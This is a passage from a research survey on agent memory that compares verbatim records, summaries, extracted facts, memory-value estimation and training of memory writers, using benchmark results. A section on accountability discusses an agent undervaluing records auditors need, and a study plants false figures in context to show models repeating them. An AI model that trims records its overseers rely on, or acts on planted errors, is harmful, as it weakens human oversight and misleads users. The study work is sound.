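Few real questions are like that. If every question concerns two bits and the reader may consult two, the reader needs no memory. Singh and Singh also tested recorded conversations in which users described what they wanted from a hotel, restaurant or attraction. Without an archive, a three-byte summary of the requirements that software had extracted from a conversation led to the same decisions as the full set of probabilities behind those requirements. The method designed for every possible question used four bytes of memory and a four-byte archive. A summary works well when the writer knows what kind of question to expect, while an archive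 suits unpredictable questions that each depend on a small part of the record.

### Exact text compared with summaries and extracted facts

Lin and colleagues compared these options on all 3,075 questions in three benchmarks: LoCoMo, LongMemEval-S and PersonaMem, which tests whether a model can follow a user's changing preferences. A model summarised each conversation in at most 4,096 bytes without seeing the questions. A keyword search returned up to 4,096 bytes of original passages. Two models then answered each question with no context, the summary, the passages, both, or the full history.

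| Benchmark and reader | Full history | Both | Passages | Summary | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo, DeepSeek Flash | 0.535 | 0.552 | 0.524 | 0.397 | 0.167 |
| LoCoMo, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.538 | 0.590 | 0.556 | 0.446 | 0.225 |
| LongMemEval-S, DeepSeek Flash | 0.668 | 0.598 | 0.410 | 0.388 | 0.080 |
| LongMemEval-S, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.662 | 0.642 | 0.418 | 0.450 | 0.098 |
| PersonaMem, DeepSeek Flash | 0.626 | 0.596 | 0.569 | 0.581 | 0.457 |
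| PersonaMem, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.593 | 0.598 | 0.503 | 0.559 | 0.365 |

Exact passages were clearly better than the summary on LoCoMo, but not on the other two benchmarks. In every row, having both was better than having either one alone, but readers with both had up to twice as much text, which may explain part of the gain. For DeepSeek Flash on PersonaMem, the gain from adding passages to the summary was too small to distinguish from zero.

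The full history scored poorly on LoCoMo because of trick questions that the conversation doesn't answer. On the 1,540 answerable questions, it scored just under 0.02 higher than the summary and passages together. The instructions also affected its score. The full history scored 0.090 below the retrieved passages when Lin and colleagues asked DeepSeek Flash for a structured answer with sources, but 0.011 above them when they asked for a short phrase.

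Whether the summary saves tokens depends on how many questions reuse it. On LoCoMo, DeepSeek Flash read about 2,170 tokens per question with the summary and passages, compared with 32,040 for the full history. Each conversation had about 200 questions, so writing the summary added about 160 tokens per question. On LongMemEval-S, each history has a single question. Writing the summary and reading to answer that question took about 115,700 tokens, slightly more than the 113,700 needed to read the history directly.

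An, who ran the type-hint experiment discussed earlier, also ran a more controlled comparison that changed only the stored text and kept the search, answering model and judge the same. One version stored the conversation verbatim in 512-character pieces. The other stored facts, decisions and events that a model had extracted, each with a short quotation. The answering model got 43.9% of 699 LoCoMo questions right with the verbatim pieces and 28.0% with the extracted items. On LongMemEval-S, it got 67.4% and 45.4% right, respectively.

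The accuracy gap between exact text and extracted facts barely changed when An gave the extracted facts as much room in the prompt, and it grew when An switched to another company's models. An also tested exact sentences about as long as the extracted facts and found that the size of the pieces explained 6.6 points of a 16.3-point gap. Most of the rest came from lost content. Deleting a random fifth of the tokens from the exact pieces reduced accuracy from 43.9% to 35.5%, and deleting four-fifths reduced it to 9.0%. A store with both exact pieces and extracted facts scored 42.5%, about as well as the exact pieces alone, so accuracy fell because extracted facts replaced the text, not because they were added.

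Extraction did better in two of An's tests. On 446 LoCoMo questions with no answer in the conversation, the system with extracted facts correctly declined 15.0% of the time and the one with exact pieces 6.5%, probably because a sparser store contains fewer passages that could be mistaken for an answer. In an artificial test where every planted fact fitted the extractor's categories, the system with extracted facts passed 81% of questions and the one with exact pieces about 25%. Extraction can therefore work well when the designer knows what kind of fact will matter. Extraction also cost less per question, but a thousand correct answers cost about the same, at $11.90 with extracted facts and $12.50 with exact pieces.

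MemPalace, a popular open-source system, stores conversations word for word and sorts them into "wings" and "rooms", after the ancient technique of memorising things by placing them in an imagined building. Its developers reported a score of 96.6% on LongMemEval. Dey and Viradecha (2026), in *Spatial Metaphors for LLM Memory*, found that an ordinary database search over the exact text gives the same score. Using the rooms to guide the search lowered it to 89.4%, and MemPalace's own compressed format lowered it to 84.2%. Dey and Viradecha therefore attribute the result to the exact text and a standard search rather than to the division into wings and rooms.

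The 96.6% is also a measure of retrieval, which counts a success whenever at least one of five returned passages comes from the right session. The final answers were about 67% accurate. Dey and Viradecha add that Mem0, a system that extracts facts, improved from about 49% to 93.4% after a redesign in April 2026. That would nearly close the gap, but such comparisons are unreliable. MemPalace's maintainers had withdrawn a similar table because it mixed retrieval scores with answer accuracy.

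Mnemon, Wang's system, keeps dated raw records and leaves most of the work until a question arrives. A language model then plans the searches, a smaller model called Jev judges which records are relevant, and the answering model receives those records. With GPT-4.1-mini answering, Mnemon scored 91.7% on LoCoMo. Wang also tested Jev-Mem, which uses the same small model to organise the conversation as it is recorded. Jev-Mem scored 84.4%, 7.3 points lower (95% interval 5.5 to 9.2), and spent about nine times as much on processing each history in advance.

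Wang acknowledges that the two systems differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate timing. Other results are less favourable to raw records. On LongMemEval-S, MemOS, which organises memories when it writes them, scored 89.2% to Mnemon's 83.8%. Mnemon also came tenth of twelve on BEAM, a benchmark whose tests include following earlier instructions and summarising whole conversations.

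Sometimes the agent can keep only part of the exact text. Li, Banerjee and Che (2026), in *EMBER*, trained a writer to choose, before seeing the question, exact excerpts totalling at most 8,192 tokens. They tested it on the LongMemEval questions and measured how much of the relevant evidence was in the store, how much of it reached the reader, and how closely the answer's words matched the reference answer (1 is a perfect match).

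| What the agent keeps | Evidence in the store | Evidence that reaches the reader | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full log, with ordinary search | 100% | 61% | 0.36 |
| Excerpts chosen with knowledge of the right evidence | 100% | 84% | 0.45 |
| Excerpts chosen by EMBER's larger writer | 32% | 31% | 0.30 |
| A summary of similar size | not measured | not measured | 0.12 |
| The most recent text | 15% | 9% | 0.08 |
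| Random excerpts | 6% | 4% | 0.04 |

Exact wording is of little use if the writer keeps the wrong passages, since both random and recent excerpts did worse than the summary. The budget was large enough to hold all the relevant evidence, so EMBER's shortfall against the ideal excerpts comes mainly from having to choose excerpts before the question is known. Keeping the full log avoids that problem, but the search then misses 39% of the evidence. A small store of the right excerpts scored higher than the full log with ordinary search.

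### Summaries of summaries

The methods in these comparisons compress a conversation once or sort it as it grows. A long-running agent may summarise its history many times, and each new summary covers a history that begins with the last one. Colaco and Lahjouji predict that errors will grow faster than linearly with the number of summaries if the agent cannot recover what it dropped, but will not grow if it can retrieve the original. They designed a small experiment to test this.

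The first half of the prediction needs an extra assumption. If each rewrite keeps a fact with probability 0.9, the chance that it is lost is 10% after one rewrite and 19% after two, so each rewrite adds less to the loss than the one before. Errors can accelerate at first when the history contains the same information in more than one place. If either of two separate mentions is enough, the chance that both are lost is 1% after one rewrite, 3.6% after two and 7.3% after three. The second half depends on the search, which may get worse as the archive fills with similar passages.

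*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* directly measures the damage from repeated summarising, using 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one game, the player sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and has to work out that two of the lamps show how to set the dials. The score is the highest of five marks that the player reaches. Every model tested scored at least 4.6 on average when it had a note of up to 300 characters stating the rules, so a short note can hold what a player needs.

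The experiment compared four ways of learning a game over eight attempts. In the basic relay, a new agent makes each attempt. It receives a 300-character note from the previous agent, then writes the next note from that note and its own attempt. In the second version, each agent plays from the same kind of note but can read the complete record of all earlier attempts before it writes the next note. In the third, each new agent receives the complete record and no note. In the fourth, a single agent makes all the attempts and remembers them. The table shows GPT-6.1 Sol's average score over the last four attempts, on the ten games where its relay lost most.

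| Arrangement | Average score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Notes written from the previous note and one attempt | 1.65 |
| Notes written from the complete record | 3.47 |
| Complete record passed on, no notes | 4.29 |
| One agent that remembers everything | 4.24 |

A new agent with the record did as well as the agent that had made all the attempts, so changing agents did no harm. Writing the note from the record recovered 70% of the relay's loss on these games, and 82% for GPT-6 Astra on its own ten worst games. For the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra, it recovered 40%. Choosing the games with the largest measured losses probably exaggerates these figures. On all 56 games, GPT-6.1 Sol recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks it had lost, or about 60%.

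The record helped because agents that relied on notes kept the rules they had found but rarely found the ones they had missed. When GPT-6.1 Sol stated a rule correctly in one note, the rule was still correct in the next 89% of the time, but a missing rule appeared in the next note only 14% of the time. On the games whose notes were graded under both conditions, late notes stated 24% of the rules when the writer had only the previous note, and 47% when it could read the record. In Arrow and Fisher's terms, the early attempts contained information whose meaning became clear only later, when the agents that relied on notes no longer had it.

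The natural policy is to write each new summary from the original record instead of from the last summary. But rereading the history each time can use many tokens, and a very long record may not fit in the writer's context window. In those cases, a longer note is a reasonable substitute. With 1,500 characters instead of 300, GPT-6.1 Sol's ordinary relay scored 3.83, slightly better than short notes written from the full record, because the agents had room to pass on observations they could not yet explain.

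### When a complete record is not enough

Standing instructions, such as the one about type hints, often share few words with the requests they govern, so a search can miss them. Wang addresses this with a background process that reads the records once and builds an index of standing instructions, changing values and topics, each linked to its source. The index added 2.5 points on LoCoMo, 4.4 on LongMemEval-S and about 6 on BEAM. The BEAM gains were concentrated in tasks such as following instructions and tracking updated facts.

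Showing the reader the whole record avoids the search but creates another problem. In *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering*, Guo and Guo (2026) gave models an access log of grants, withdrawals, reinstatements and expiry dates, and asked whether a service currently had permission to act. The test logs came in pairs with opposite answers. The logs in each pair differed only in the order or one detail of the deciding events, so a model could not succeed by picking up the general tone of the log.

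Models with 7 to 32 billion parameters answered 72 to 86% of questions correctly after 8 or 16 events, but only 48 to 55% after 256, about the level of guessing. Two reasoning models with 32 billion parameters got 96% and 98% right when given only the current state of the permissions. A stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, was still 95% accurate with the log at 256 events. At 1,024 events, it scored 87% with the log and 99% with the current state, which took about a twentieth of the tokens. Better models will probably stay accurate on longer logs, but rereading the log will still take more tokens as it grows.

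Ordinary search doesn't solve the problem, because the withdrawn permission and the one that replaced it look alike. Guo and Guo prove that if the log has $m$ events about one permission, and a search that ignores their order returns $b$ of them, the average error on such pairs is at least

$$\frac12-\frac{b}{m-1}$$

A reader that sees only 10 of 101 events is wrong at least 40% of the time. At 256 events, a search that selected the events the current permission depends on did as well as the explicit state.

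The explicit state also has to come from a reliable process. Guo and Guo asked a 14-billion-parameter model to keep its own list of current permissions and rewrite it every 16 events. After 256 events, its answers were no better than guessing. The list had spare room, but it included the relevant service in only 8 of 80 cases. The same model read individual log lines almost perfectly, and accuracy rose to 80% when a program applied the access rules to those readings.

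This is good evidence for replacing a log with a computed state when the designer knows both the rule and the kind of question that will follow. It doesn't show that the agent should delete the log. If the access policy changes, the program can replay the log under the new rule, but it may not be able to work out the new permissions from the old state.

Storage is cheap, but keeping personal information can be harmful or unlawful. The European Union's data protection law, for example, forbids organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it and gives people a right to have it erased in many circumstances. Wang notes that raw records retain everything an extractor would have discarded. Indexes and summaries repeat some of that information, so a deletion policy has to cover them too. An agent that cannot trace a sentence in its summary to the original passage will struggle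 to delete all the copies.

The risk of a leak belongs in $c$, the cost of keeping the record. In the database example, the record was worth $7.60. If it also contained customer details, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a leak that would do $10,000 of harm, the expected harm would be $10 and the agent should delete it. Better still, the agent could remove the customer details and keep the discussion of the database.

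### Does accountability need a separate value?

People often want an exact record so that they can check what an agent did. Value of information can measure most of this benefit if it covers other people's decisions as well as the agent's. For example, an auditor has to decide whether to reverse a payment, and a customer has to decide whether to trust the agent with another one. The measure should include their questions in the task distribution and the harm from their mistakes in the loss function.

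Unlike the agent, these readers may not trust the writer. Suppose a summary states that a manager approved a payment, and an auditor believes that 5% of such statements are wrong. Reversing a valid payment has a loss of 1, and letting an invalid one stand has a loss of 30. With only the summary, the auditor's expected loss is 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 from letting the payment stand and 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 from reversing it, so the auditor reverses it. With the original exchange, the auditor makes the right decision and loses nothing. The exchange is therefore worth 0.95 per audited payment to this auditor, provided the agent could not have altered it, and nothing to a reader who fully trusts the summary.

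An agent that values memories by how useful they are for its own future tasks will tend to undervalue the exact record. It may treat its summary as accurate, and evidence of its past mistakes may not help much with its next job. That evidence is often what an auditor needs most. This is a reason to let the people responsible for the agent decide how long it keeps its records.

Deterrence is harder to include in decision loss. A person or an agent that expects a check may act more carefully even if nobody ever opens the record. This affects decisions made while the history is being produced, but decision loss measures only the effect on readers' later decisions, with the history taken as given. To capture deterrence, a designer would have to compare the agent's whole course of action with and without record-keeping.

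Some records must be kept or deleted regardless of their value. For example, a law may require a company to keep its payment records for several years, or to delete a customer's messages on request. The agent has no choice about those records, so it compares costs and benefits only for the rest.

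## Can an agent estimate what a memory will be worth?

To weigh the benefits of each memory against its drawbacks, an agent needs to estimate what the memory will be worth. The earlier formula for a single fact multiplies the chance that a request needs the fact by the expected loss from not having it, but an agent rarely knows either number. Decision loss can still be the right standard for judging a memory, but an agent can't apply it without estimating both.

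*MemRefine* (2026) explains why a system cannot search for the best way to shrink its store of memories. The system has not seen the future queries, and to test one candidate store it must run the whole pipeline, including retrieval and the answering model. There are also too many candidates to test, since a store of only 30 items has over a billion subsets.

Testing memories one at a time would be quicker, but the result depends on which other memories the reader has. *Causal Memory Policy* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) found that on one set of questions, accuracy stayed near 0.2 until the reader had every memory the question required, then jumped to 0.73. If a question requires three memories, adding one of them to an empty context barely raises accuracy, while removing it from the full set lowers accuracy by about 0.5.

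Deleting a useful memory is a hard mistake to correct, because the agent gets no further evidence of what that memory was worth. If the agent keeps a useless memory instead, it can find that out and delete it later.

### Measuring worth by experiment

Behnam and Wang define a stored memory's worth as the average result with it in the store minus the average result without it. But a stored memory can affect an answer only if the search shows it to the reader. For a memory $m$ and a query $q$, they therefore write

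$$U(m\mid q)=P(m\in R\mid q)\cdot U_R(m\mid q)$$

where $R$ is the set of memories the search returns and $U_R$ is the gain from putting $m$ in front of the reader. If the search never returns $m$, its measured worth is zero even if it contains the answer. An agent that relied on this figure would delete the memory when the real fault lay in the search. This is a common problem. On part of LongMemEval, the search never returned 61 of the 113 memories that the questions needed. On LoCoMo, it missed 67%.

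Causal Memory Policy lets the search choose only some of the reader's memories and draws the others at random from a pool of about 32 to 36. The reader sees up to six memories at a time. The draw is balanced so that every memory in the pool appears about equally often. With 90 trials, two random places and a pool of 32, each memory appears five or six times. A memory's estimated worth is the average score in the trials where it was drawn minus the average score in the rest. Since chance decides when a memory appears, easy questions cannot systematically favour one memory. The estimate is still rough, with a standard error of about 0.21 for six appearances if the reader is right half the time.

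Behnam and Wang report the AUC, which is the probability that a needed memory gets a higher estimate than an unneeded one. Guessing gives 0.5. On LongMemEval, randomly removing memories from the store gave 0.542, and randomising what the reader saw gave 0.664. On LoCoMo, where many questions share one store, the AUC was 0.784 when the estimate was for a known question, but 0.581 when they pooled the results over questions.

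An agent deciding what to delete doesn't know the next question, so it has to pool its estimates of a memory's worth across questions. Averaging weakens the signal because most of the needed memories mattered to only one question in 30. A memory that adds 0.3 to the score on that question adds only 0.01 on average. Taking each memory's highest estimate over all the questions avoids this, but then almost every memory seems worth keeping. In a further test, no pooled score correlated above 0.10 with what the memories contributed to a separate set of questions. Behnam and Wang therefore present their method as a way to measure a memory's worth for a known query and don't claim that it can be used to decide what to keep.

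They blame the use of one score per memory. But an agent that can't see the query has to score each memory by its average value over queries to minimize decision loss, at least when the values of separate memories add up. The benchmark is probably part of the problem, because if a memory matters to only one question, its usefulness for that question is no reason to expect it to help with another. Needs recur in ordinary life, as Anderson and Schooler found in headlines and email, so past usefulness may be a better guide there.

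The method also includes a deletion rule that accounts for deletion being permanent. If a deletion would affect ten times as many future queries as the agent will face before it can reconsider keeping the memory, the agent should delete the memory only if its estimated worth is at least 0.9 standard errors below zero. The agent therefore keeps a memory when there is no evidence either way. With this ratio, the agent lost 5.2 needed memories for every 100 places it freed, compared with 10.9 when the estimates came from randomly removing memories from the store.

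However, Behnam and Wang made sure that the pool contained the needed memories. The practical rules they tried for choosing a pool found almost none of those memories. Simpler policies that don't estimate worth also selected needed memories for deletion less often, at no more than 0.11 times the rate expected by chance, compared with 0.68 times for Causal Memory Policy.

### Predicting worth before the query

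An agent can also learn which kinds of memory tend to be useful. Chen and Cheng (2026), in *Learning What to Remember*, give each turn of a conversation a score

$$V(m)=\sum_i w_i f_i(m)$$

where each $f_i$ is a feature between 0 and 1 and $w_i$ is its weight. They propose seven features drawn from research on human memory. Four were active in their experiments: emotional intensity, relevance to the current goal, relevance to the user, and reliability, which ranks what the user said above what the model said. The other three, including usefulness for tasks, were set to zero because they need data that the experiments did not collect.

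The weights all start at 1. The learning program changes some of them at random, keeps the change if the system then retains more of the evidence needed to answer the training questions, and repeats. Chen and Cheng tested the learned weights on 479 LongMemEval conversations of about 500 turns each, with the system keeping 30% of the turns. The table shows the share of the needed evidence that the system kept.

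| How the system scores each turn | Question known | Question unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Four features with learned weights | 0.993 | 0.770 |
| Four features with equal weights | 0.939 | 0.657 |
| Relevance to the user only | 0.518 | 0.518 |
| Recency only | not applicable | 0.368 |
| Relevance to the goal only | 0.979 | 0.286 |

Selecting memories by their similarity to the goal keeps nearly all the evidence when the question is known, because the goal is then the question itself. When the question is unknown, the goal is the topic of the current session, and selection by similarity does no better than random selection, which would keep 0.300 of the evidence. A test that lets a memory system see the question before it decides what to forget is therefore a poor measure of how well it forgets.

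The learned weights retain clearly more evidence than equal weights or recency, but they estimate only part of a memory's value. Every piece of evidence counts the same, so the score reflects the chance that a question will need a turn and ignores how serious a mistake would be. A nut allergy and a seat preference would get equal credit. Chen and Cheng also measured how much evidence survived rather than how many answers were correct. If a question needs two turns and each independently has a 77% chance of surviving, both survive only 59% of the time. The largest weight, 0.64, went to reliability. That may suit LongMemEval, whose questions are mostly about the user, better than it suits a coding agent, whose vital facts may be in error messages.

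*WhenLoss* (2026) describes a more direct approach, in which a language model writes a list of likely future questions and compresses the conversation with those questions in mind. On LongMemEval, answers from the whole stored memory scored only 0.04 below answers from the original evidence, the smallest loss of any system tested. Predicting questions is a practical way to give an agent a task distribution. It should work best for questions that are easy to anticipate, so the designer may still have to add rare but serious ones.

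### Learning from what happens

An agent in use can revise its estimates as results come in. DeMem does this by trying actions and recording their rewards, and Chen and Paracha (2026), in *Leto*, use the user's reactions. They define the utility of supplying memory $M$ for request $x$ as

$$U(x,M)=y(x,M)-y(x,\varnothing)$$

where $y$ is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails. This is realised value for a single request.

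Leto keeps every conversation and extracts short facts that point back to the original messages. Each memory starts with a forecast $u_0$ between 0 and 1. After the system has supplied the memory $n$ times, its index is

$$u=\frac{k\,u_0+\sum_{i=1}^{n}o_i}{k+n}$$

Here $o_i$ is 1 after a good sign, such as the user confirming the answer, and 0 after a bad one, such as a correction. The forecast counts as much as $k$ observations. Suppose $u_0=0.5$, $k=4$, and the user corrects the agent the first three times it uses a memory. The index falls to 2/7, or about 0.29. If the system supplies only memories with an index of at least 0.3, it stops using this one and gets no more evidence about it, even if the corrections were about something else.

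Chen and Paracha acknowledge that the index is a heuristic and does not estimate $U$. All the memories supplied for one answer share its outcome, so a useless memory can get credit and a correct one can get blame. The damage is reversible because a low index hides a memory without deleting it.

Leto scored 60.5% on PrefEval, which tests whether an agent follows a preference the user stated earlier. The next-best memory system scored 44.2%. Leto also writes a standing profile of the user and supplies it with every request, which probably explains much of that lead, so the score is weak evidence that the utility index itself works.

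*Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (Strauss, Sotirakis and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating the value of information itself. Its example is a robot that replaces a control board in an appliance. The connectors look identical, so the robot must observe how they are attached before it unplugs them. That observation helps hundreds of steps later, when the robot has to put each cable back.

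The proposed method first uses recorded runs to learn how good each action is when the robot has its full history. It then hides parts of the history and learns which action the robot would choose from what remains. Scoring that choice with the full history shows how much the hidden parts were worth. If $U_t(A)$ is the value of the choice at step $t$ from the observations in $A$, then a further set $T$ is worth

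$$U_t(A\cup T)-U_t(A)$$

The robot would retrieve the set of observations with the greatest value after subtracting a fixed penalty for each one. It would use the same quantity to credit the action of looking at the connectors earlier. Because the method values sets, it can identify two observations that are useful only together. When several observations are redundant, it credits the earliest with what they share.

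The estimator addresses the problem of interactions directly, but Strauss and colleagues have not yet implemented it. Their pilot instead trained a retrieval system with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. It reached a mean return of 0.95 after 590,000 steps, compared with 1.38 million steps for a system that could not retrieve. The system without retrieval used its own movements as a substitute for memory. It waited or turned differently depending on what it had seen, and later worked out the cue from those movements.

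### Training the writer on the reader's results

A writer does not need an explicit estimate for each memory if training can teach it to write memories that work. As Shen and Li did, the developer scores what a reader $\pi$ does with each memory and adjusts the writer to make high-scoring memories more likely. For a fixed set of histories, the expected loss with full information, $R^*(H)$, doesn't depend on the writer. Reducing the reader's average loss therefore also reduces

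$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(Y,Q,\pi(M,Q))\big]-R^*(H)\ \ge\ D(M)$$

The left side is decision loss plus the reader's own mistakes, averaged over the training tasks. Training by final reward is therefore a way to learn decision loss for one reader and one task distribution, which the developer sets by choosing the training tasks.

It is hard to tell from a single score at the end of a long run which rewrite of the memory helped. *SAM* (2026) addresses this by branching. Whenever the agent consults its memory, the memory model produces several summaries, a fixed model continues the task from each one, and each summary's score is the average result of its branches.

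Tang, Liu and Sarabi (2026), in *Learning What to Remember*, a different paper with the same main title as Chen and Cheng's, compare the memory just before and just after each rewrite. Their writer goes through a long document in pieces of 1,024 tokens and keeps a memory of at most 256. A reader that does not change uses the memory to extract information from each piece. If $F_{t,j}$ is the reader's score on piece $j$ with the memory from step $t$, the gain from rewrite $t$ is

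$$G_t=\sum_{j\ge t}\big(F_{t,j}-F_{t-1,j}\big)$$

Suppose the old memory scores 0.5 on the current piece and on each of the next two, and the new one scores 0.4, 0.7 and 0.7. The rewrite lowers the current score by 0.1 but raises the total by 0.3. Training also credits each rewrite with the gains of the rewrites after it. Subtracting the old memory's scores makes the signal less noisy without changing the goal of training, because the writer can no longer affect those scores. Of the four reward schemes that Tang and colleagues compared, including one based only on the final score, theirs was the only one that consistently beat having no memory. Shen and Li, who did not subtract the old memory's scores, found a gain when the reader needed facts soon but not after long delays.

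Tang and colleagues trained the writer on scientific papers and then tested it on websites' privacy policies without further training. The table shows F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of correct items that the reader finds.

| Writer | Papers: entities | Papers: relations | Policies: entities | Policies: relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
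| Before training | 37.8 | 15.5 | 38.4 | 21.3 |
| After training | 51.3 | 26.5 | 39.2 | 22.9 |
| Gain | 13.5 | 11.0 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

Tang and colleagues conclude that the writer transfers to the new domain. Its memories there were 30% shorter and slightly better, but most of the improvement in accuracy did not carry over. The writer transferred better to new readers. Six models from four families all did better on the scientific papers with its memories than with no memory, although this comparison doesn't show how much the training contributed.

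Transfer seems easier between similar tasks. *Memory-R1* (2025) trained a system on LoCoMo alone and reports that it also improved on two other benchmarks of questions about long conversations. *Memory-R2* (2026) also reports strong results on benchmarks outside its training data. *EvoDisco* (2026) took a memory-management policy learned on simulated household tasks and applied it to online shopping, operating-system and database tasks. The policy scored 2.0 to 4.4 points below policies trained for each of those tasks. The paper didn't compare it with an untrained policy, so the result doesn't show how much the household training helped.

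Small tests often can't distinguish between rules for which memories to keep. In *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), agents with memories from 100 training tasks solved 47 to 49 of 50 new tasks of the same kind, while an agent without memory solved 39. Memory clearly helped, but scores under the different rules were only one or two tasks apart.

A developer who doesn't know what users will ask can train on a wider mix of tasks. The evidence comes mainly from training readers. *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) kept the training method the same and varied the questions. On LongMemEval, F1 (here on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.141 without training, 0.147 after training on LoCoMo, 0.151 after training on LongMemEval, and 0.155 after training on both. These differences are small, and the mixed set was also the largest. The pattern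 was more consistent in *Just-In-Time Agent Memory with Runtime Agentic Research* (2026), where training on the full mixture of tasks beat training on any one type of task on all four benchmarks.

### When free information hurts

For an ideal reader, no memory is worse than an empty one. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of someone who uses it correctly. If $u(a)$ is the utility of action $a$ and $m$ is what a note says, then

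$$\mathbb{E}_m\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a)\mid m]\Big]\ \ge\ \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a)]$$

On the left side, the reader sees the note and picks the best action given its contents. The right side is the best the reader can do without the note. The reader could ignore the note and act as they would have without it, so choosing separately for each possible note can't be worse on average. A true note can still lead to a bad result in a particular case. The theorem assumes that the reader knows how reliable the note is and so gives an unreliable note less weight.

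Language models often use notes less well than they could. In a test reported in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the retrieved memory contained the correct value in 55 cases, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. Ignoring a note only wastes its value, but trusting a bad one can leave the agent worse off than having no note. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examined tasks that an agent reliably solved without memory but failed with it, and traced 52% of the failures to a memory item that the agent had followed, usually a wrong one.

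An average can hide harm like this. Chen and Paracha counted how often each memory system turned failure into success and how often it turned success into failure. On multiple-choice questions about users' preferences in several areas of life, Letta helped in 12.7% of cases and hurt in 14.7%, so the agent would have done slightly better without it. Yet Letta's memories matched the users' true preferences better than any other system's. Another system, Leto, helped in 19.1% of cases and hurt in 3.8% on the same questions.

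Repeated rewriting can also turn a useful memory into a harmful one. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), agents kept condensing their experience into general lessons. Their results improved or held steady at first, then declined. In some cases, they ended up doing worse than the same agents without memory.

### A wrong answer without its source

*Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) isolates one way a memory can be worse than none. A model gets an arithmetic problem, such as the total price of 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2. The prompt also contains a false claim that the pens come to $27, which leads the model to a total of $55 instead of $46. After several more turns that rely on the wrong figure, a short note replaces the conversation. In a new session, the model sees only this note and a correction that tells it to recheck the cost of the pens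 without giving the right answer.

Kwon compared "lossy" notes, which gave the wrong total and omitted the quantities and prices, with "source-first" notes, which kept the quantities and prices but omitted the total. The two models tested in full, Llama 3.1 8B and Grok 4.3, recovered the right answer 99 to 100% of the time from the shortest source-first notes and never from the shortest lossy ones. Padding the lossy note with neutral text to at least the length of the source-first note made no difference.

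Neither model could have found the right total without the prices. Both declined to answer every time when given an empty note, but with the lossy note, Llama gave a wrong answer 17% of the time and Grok 57%. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and asking the user has a loss of 0.2, Grok's expected loss is 0.2 with the empty note and 0.57 × 1 + 0.43 × 0.2 ≈ 0.66 with the lossy one, so the lossy note's realised value is about −0.46. An ideal reader would have concluded from the correction that $55 was probably wrong, and asked the user.

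The lossy note was worse than the empty one for four of the eight models and better for none. The other four, all from OpenAI and Anthropic, declined to answer with either note. But when Kwon required a number and gave them no option to decline, they failed too.

| Model with the lossy note | Wrong answer when free to decline | Repeats the wrong total when a number is required |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 49% |
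| Grok 4.3 | 57% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 85% |

An agent required to give a number also gives wrong answers when its note is empty, but none of those answers matched the planted total. The lossy note therefore adds a consistent error, which is harder to notice than a random one if other steps rely on the same figure.

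Using a stronger model to write the memory sometimes solves the problem. When Llama wrote an ordinary running summary of the conversation, Llama as the reader recovered the right answer 38% of the time. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the summary for the same reader, this rose to 88%, because Sonnet kept the prices. Sonnet did not fix Mem0, the system that extracts separate facts. With Llama as the writer, Mem0's memories contained an average of 38 numbers that were not in the conversation, and this problem got worse with Sonnet. A stronger reader can't make up for the missing source, since Opus also recovered nothing from the lossy arithmetic notes.

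These tests exaggerate how often a memory is worse than none, because every conversation contained a planted error and the lossy notes always kept it. The effect was milder when the model made the errors itself. In τ-bench, a test in which agents handle customer service requests, the lossy note was not consistently worse than an empty one, because some weaker models took wrong actions even from an empty note.

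In the τ-bench results, the harm from a lossy note depended heavily on the agent's tools and model. GPT-5.4 always passed the customer to a person when it had a tool for doing so. Without the tool, it made the wrong exchange 79% of the time, while Opus 4.8 did so only 4% of the time and usually refused to act. A developer who changes the model or its tools therefore has to measure the value of the agent's memories again.
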